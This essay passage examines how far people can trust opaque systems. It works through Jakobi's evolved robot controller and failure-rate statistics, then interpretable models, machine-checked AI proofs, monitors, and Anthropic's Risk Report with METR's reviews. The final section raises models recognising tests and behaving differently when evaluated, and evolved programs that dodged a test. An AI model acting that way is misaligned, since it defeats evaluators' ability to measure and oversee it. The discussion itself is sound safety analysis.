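For the gantry, Jakobi used a white triangle and a white near-square, each 20 cm wide and 22.5 cm high. Each visual input was now a single pixel at an evolved position, whereas the original patches had averaged 25 pixels.

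The simulation modelled how the robot moved and very little about what it saw:

| What the pixel points at | Simulated brightness (0 to 15) |
|---|---|
| Either white shape | Between 14 and 15 |
| Dark wall | Between 0 and 13 |
| Floor or ceiling | Anything from 0 to 15 |

In each trial, the program varied the values within these ranges at random over time, varied them as the robot turned, or kept them fixed. Only the gap between the wall's range and the shapes' range was present in every trial. Readings from the floor or ceiling carried no information, so a controller had no reason to use them.

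Jakobi also put the triangle on the left in half the trials and on the right in the rest, which stopped controllers from just heading for one end of the wall. The program tilted the camera's view, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and changed how quickly the robot responded to its motors. These changes covered known faults in the real gantry, which had a slightly warped mirror, loose drive belts and rollers that slid instead of rolling.

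A typical successful controller took nearly 6,000 generations to evolve. With 100 candidates per generation and eight trials each, that is about 4.8 million simulated trials, compared with roughly 4,000 trials on the gantry for the original triangle controller and its ancestors. Running the 4.8 million trials on the real gantry would have taken over three years of continuous driving, while simulating them took about 12 hours on one workstation.

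Jakobi then tested this controller on the gantry with the lamps flickering. The robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right, and in 97 with it on the left. It turned clockwise, turned faster when the square came into view, and drove at the triangle after finding it, correcting its course as it went.

Jakobi looked into each of the five failures. In one, Jakobi had blocked the lights while polishing the gantry's rails. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no obvious reason. The other three began at the starting point furthest from the triangle. Each time, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and had to spin all the way round again. In two of these runs it then set off towards the triangle but ran out of time, and in the third it missed again. Jakobi thought all three would almost certainly have succeeded with more time.

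### What the method can and cannot guarantee

It was possible to learn something about what the network relied on without reading the network. The program had varied every feature outside Jakobi's list, as far as Jakobi could identify them, and a controller that depended on one of those features would probably have failed in many of its simulated trials. The claim that nobody knows what the system relies on is therefore partly wrong, because the method rules out some features in advance. Robotics researchers now use a similar approach, called domain randomisation, to train neural networks in simulation.

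However, the method still depends on the list being right. Jakobi concedes that accidental features of a simulation can be hard to spot, and evolution can still use any that the programmer fails to vary. Some permitted features may also be less dependable than the programmer thought. In this simulation, for example, both shapes were always brighter than the wall. The controller would presumably treat a grey paper triangle with a brightness reading of 10 as wall, and it might treat a sunlit patch of wall with a reading of 14 as part of a shape.

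The test under the lamps was demanding, but Jakobi had chosen the brightness ranges to fit what the camera recorded under those same lamps. The 195 successes are therefore strong evidence that the controller could handle a kind of variation Jakobi had planned for, and much weaker evidence about anything else.

Restricting a solution in this way also has drawbacks. Thompson's tone discriminator could never have evolved under these rules, because nobody knew enough about the chip's stray physical effects to list them. And if the simulation varies too much, no candidate does well reliably and the search makes no progress.

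### Two patches or eight pixels

Jakobi first used the same type of network, genetic algorithm and score as Harvey and colleagues, to allow a direct comparison. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller, and Jakobi concluded that networks of this type probably could not be robust enough. The controller that succeeded used a different type of network, with 47 neurons and 8 pixel inputs, compared with ten active units and two patches in the original triangle controller.

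The original solution may have been so simple only because the lighting was so steady, since a pair of brightness values is more useful when brightness always means the same thing. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because much more changed than the lighting.

The new networks could evolve the strength of each link and the threshold of each unit, which were fixed in the old ones. On a scale of 0 to 1, the brightest wall reading is 13/15, or 0.87, and the darkest reading from a shape is 14/15, or 0.93. A new unit could separate the shapes from the wall by evolving a threshold of 0.9. The only sharp cut-off in an old unit was the veto threshold at 0.75, so several units would have had to combine to create one at 0.9. Each old unit also added noise of up to 0.1 to its input, which is more than the 0.07 gap between the two readings. The old networks may have failed because their parts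 were too coarse, and extra inputs might not have helped.

The counts also aren't comparable, because those for the original controller include only the parts that did something, while those for Jakobi's network include everything. Jakobi doesn't report removing any of the network's neurons or pixels to see whether it needed them. The genotype gave each neuron a one-in-four chance of receiving a pixel, so a network of 47 neurons would have about twelve pixel inputs by chance, and the eight it had don't show that the task required many. The new robot did use fewer pixels of its camera image than the original, whose two patches sampled 50.

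Evolving the new type of network with only two inputs under the same variation would show whether two are enough in changing light. Jakobi doesn't report such a run, so a two-input controller might have worked under the lamps.

### How much 200 trials can show

The two sets of tests together had 195 successes in 200 trials, or 97.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 94% to 99%. If someone repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would include the true rate.

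These test results are good for a research robot, but many uses need much lower failure rates, which take far more testing to demonstrate. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, this chance has to be under 5% when p is 1 in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 25 seconds per trial, as in the first gantry task, the driving alone would take about 21 hours.

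| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Driving time at 25 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 21 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 | 2.4 years |

A single failure increases the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 to about 4,750, which would take 33 hours. Such a test would also have been tedious, because the gantry's motors jammed and its software crashed so often that Jakobi had to watch all 200 trials and restart it.

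A system can also fail more often under some conditions than its overall success rate suggests. Three of the robot's five failures in Jakobi's tests came from one starting point with the triangle on the left. The robot rotated through four starting points, so it made 25 attempts in that setup and failed 12% of them. Someone who always used that setup should expect a success rate nearer 88% than 97.5%, although 25 trials are too few for a precise estimate.

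These figures apply only if future trials come from the same mix of conditions as past ones. A million trials of the original controllers under steady light would have given a very narrow interval around 80%, but the robots would still have failed when somebody switched on the lamps.

Testers can partly avoid this problem by drawing their trials at random from actual use. The failure rate then reflects unforeseen conditions in proportion to how often they occur, as long as people keep using the system in the same way. But the trials may still miss rare conditions. If one use in 10,000 involves a particular kind of lighting, there is about a 26% chance that 3,000 random trials will include it.

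### Trusting a long record

People trust many things that they don't understand, simply because those things have worked. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane and colleagues worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Passengers trust pilots, though nobody knows in much detail how a pilot's brain controls an aircraft.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this attitude for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Some simulations involve too many calculations for any person to follow. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives accurate results most of the time. This position, which they call computational reliabilism, draws on a broader theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer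 can't explain how the process works.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check the program against its mathematical model and against real data. They can test whether the results hold when the assumptions change, look at the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and draw on expert judgement.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that trust always requires understanding. It is a weaker answer to those who argue for caution, since they accept trust based on results and ask how far it extends. A process is reliable only under some range of conditions. The same evolved controller was about 80% reliable in steady light and useless under flickering lamps. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem, because one event is an example of many processes, each with its own success rate.

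An evolved controller also offers less of this evidence than a typical simulation does. A weather simulation may be too long to follow, but people wrote its equations and know what they describe. Nobody had such a model to check the Sussex controller against, or a history of similar controllers in other settings.

Aspirin's record is much broader. Millions of people of different ages and states of health have taken the same compound, and human bodies are similar enough for one person's experience to be relevant to another's. Even so, researchers did not link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections, until the early 1980s. A rare harm can go unnoticed despite a long record if nobody is looking for it in the right group. A trained system's record has a further weakness, because retraining can change how the system works while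 its name stays the same.

### Building systems that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued for a different remedy in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She thinks that when a decision could seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can understand from the start. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model.

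One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced an alternative with three rules, which predicts a new arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

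This list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one county in Florida. Rudin argues that opaque models often have little or no advantage when the inputs are meaningful categories like these.

When a readable system works as well as an opaque one, there seems to be no good reason to choose the opaque one for an important decision. The choice is harder when the input is a camera image, in which no single pixel means much. Researchers have built readable systems for images too, but usually by deciding in advance which objects or features the system should recognise, and the recognition may itself use a network that nobody can read.

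A readable system isn't necessarily robust. A person could have written the Sussex controller's rule by hand, as "drive when patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is dark, and otherwise turn". If that rule used the same cut-off for "bright" as the evolved version, it would also fail under the lamps. But a reader could ask what "bright" means and notice that the answer depends on the lighting. The readable *Pong* agents learned the same shortcut that the opaque ones appear to have learned, but the researchers could see it and remove it.

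Jakobi's controller for the gantry robot gives some reason to doubt Rudin's view. A 47-neuron network with feedback is much harder to read than a one-line rule, yet it worked under the lamps and was tested in 200 trials. Most people would choose an unreadable network that has passed tests in varied light over a readable rule that fails in ordinary daylight. A readable controller that had passed the same tests would be best, but there is no report of anyone trying to write one.

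### Outputs that a machine can check

People can trust some outputs without a track record or an understanding of the system that produced them, because they can check each output directly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods.

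According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), almost nobody understood any of these proofs when they came out. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, could not read the paper without help from AI. She called its central construction "some alien craziness". She would have preferred a more natural proof, and thought there might be one.

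So both the proof and the system that found it were opaque to the people best placed to understand them. The proof checker Lean has nevertheless verified a formal version of the proof. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the part of the program that enforces those rules is small enough for experts to examine. People have to trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement is the Unique Games Conjecture, but they don't have to trust the AI.

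The length of a proof hardly affects whether a program can check it. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean version is 17.4 million lines long. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need about 200 days to finish it.

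A robot's controller can't offer the assurance that a checked proof does. A checker can examine the whole proof before anyone relies on it, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on outside conditions such as lighting. A controller produces a stream of motor commands, and whether each one is right depends on where the robot is, what is around it and what happens next. For example, "drive forward" is correct if the triangle is ahead and wrong if the rectangle is.

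To check that command, a monitor would have to know where the triangle was. This was possible in the Sussex arena because the gantry tracked the robot's position and the shapes stayed where the researchers had put them. Outside the laboratory, a monitor would need its own way of recognising the triangle. If it could do that reliably under any lighting, it could steer the robot instead of the controller. If it couldn't, people would have the same doubts about it as about the controller. Timing is also a problem, because someone can reject a bad proof without harm, but the robot may have hit the wall by the time a monitor sees the result of a bad command.

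Mathematicians can prove some properties of controllers, such as that a particular network will never drive the robot at full speed when a distance sensor reads below some value. Such proofs are useful, but they cover only the stated property. Concluding that the robot won't hit anyone also requires assumptions about how the sensor responds to people, dark clothing and bright sun. These assumptions play the same role as Jakobi's list of permitted features and can be wrong in the same ways.

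Narrow checks are easier, such as the switches at the ends of the gantry's rails that detected when the robot had gone as far as it could. Switches like these can limit the damage from a bad controller even if nobody knows whether it is steering the robot toward a triangle or a spot of light.

### Trusting a system because it can do little harm

AI companies now have to make this kind of judgement about models too large for anyone to understand fully. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that the company's models could cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low. The first of the report's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

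Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

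Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say its comments changed none of their conclusions.

If a system is too weak to do harm, people can trust it to be safe without knowing what it relies on. Nobody at Sussex had to understand a controller to know that it wouldn't hurt anyone, because the robot moved at no more than about 20 cm per second inside a frame. This is a sound basis for trust, and often the best one available for an opaque system, but it lasts only as long as the system stays weak.

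It also depends on knowing how weak the system is, and people find that out mostly by testing it. Anthropic lists several ways its tests could mislead, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The second possibility is a particular problem for the argument for caution, which at least allows trust under conditions like those tested. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, real use always differs from the tests in a way that affects its behaviour. Ofria's self-copying programs did something similar when they stopped copying themselves when given the inputs that the test always used.

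METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a different part of the same report, and METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. That threshold doesn't measure misalignment, but when a model can do more of a researcher's work, there is less reason to assume it is too weak to do serious harm.
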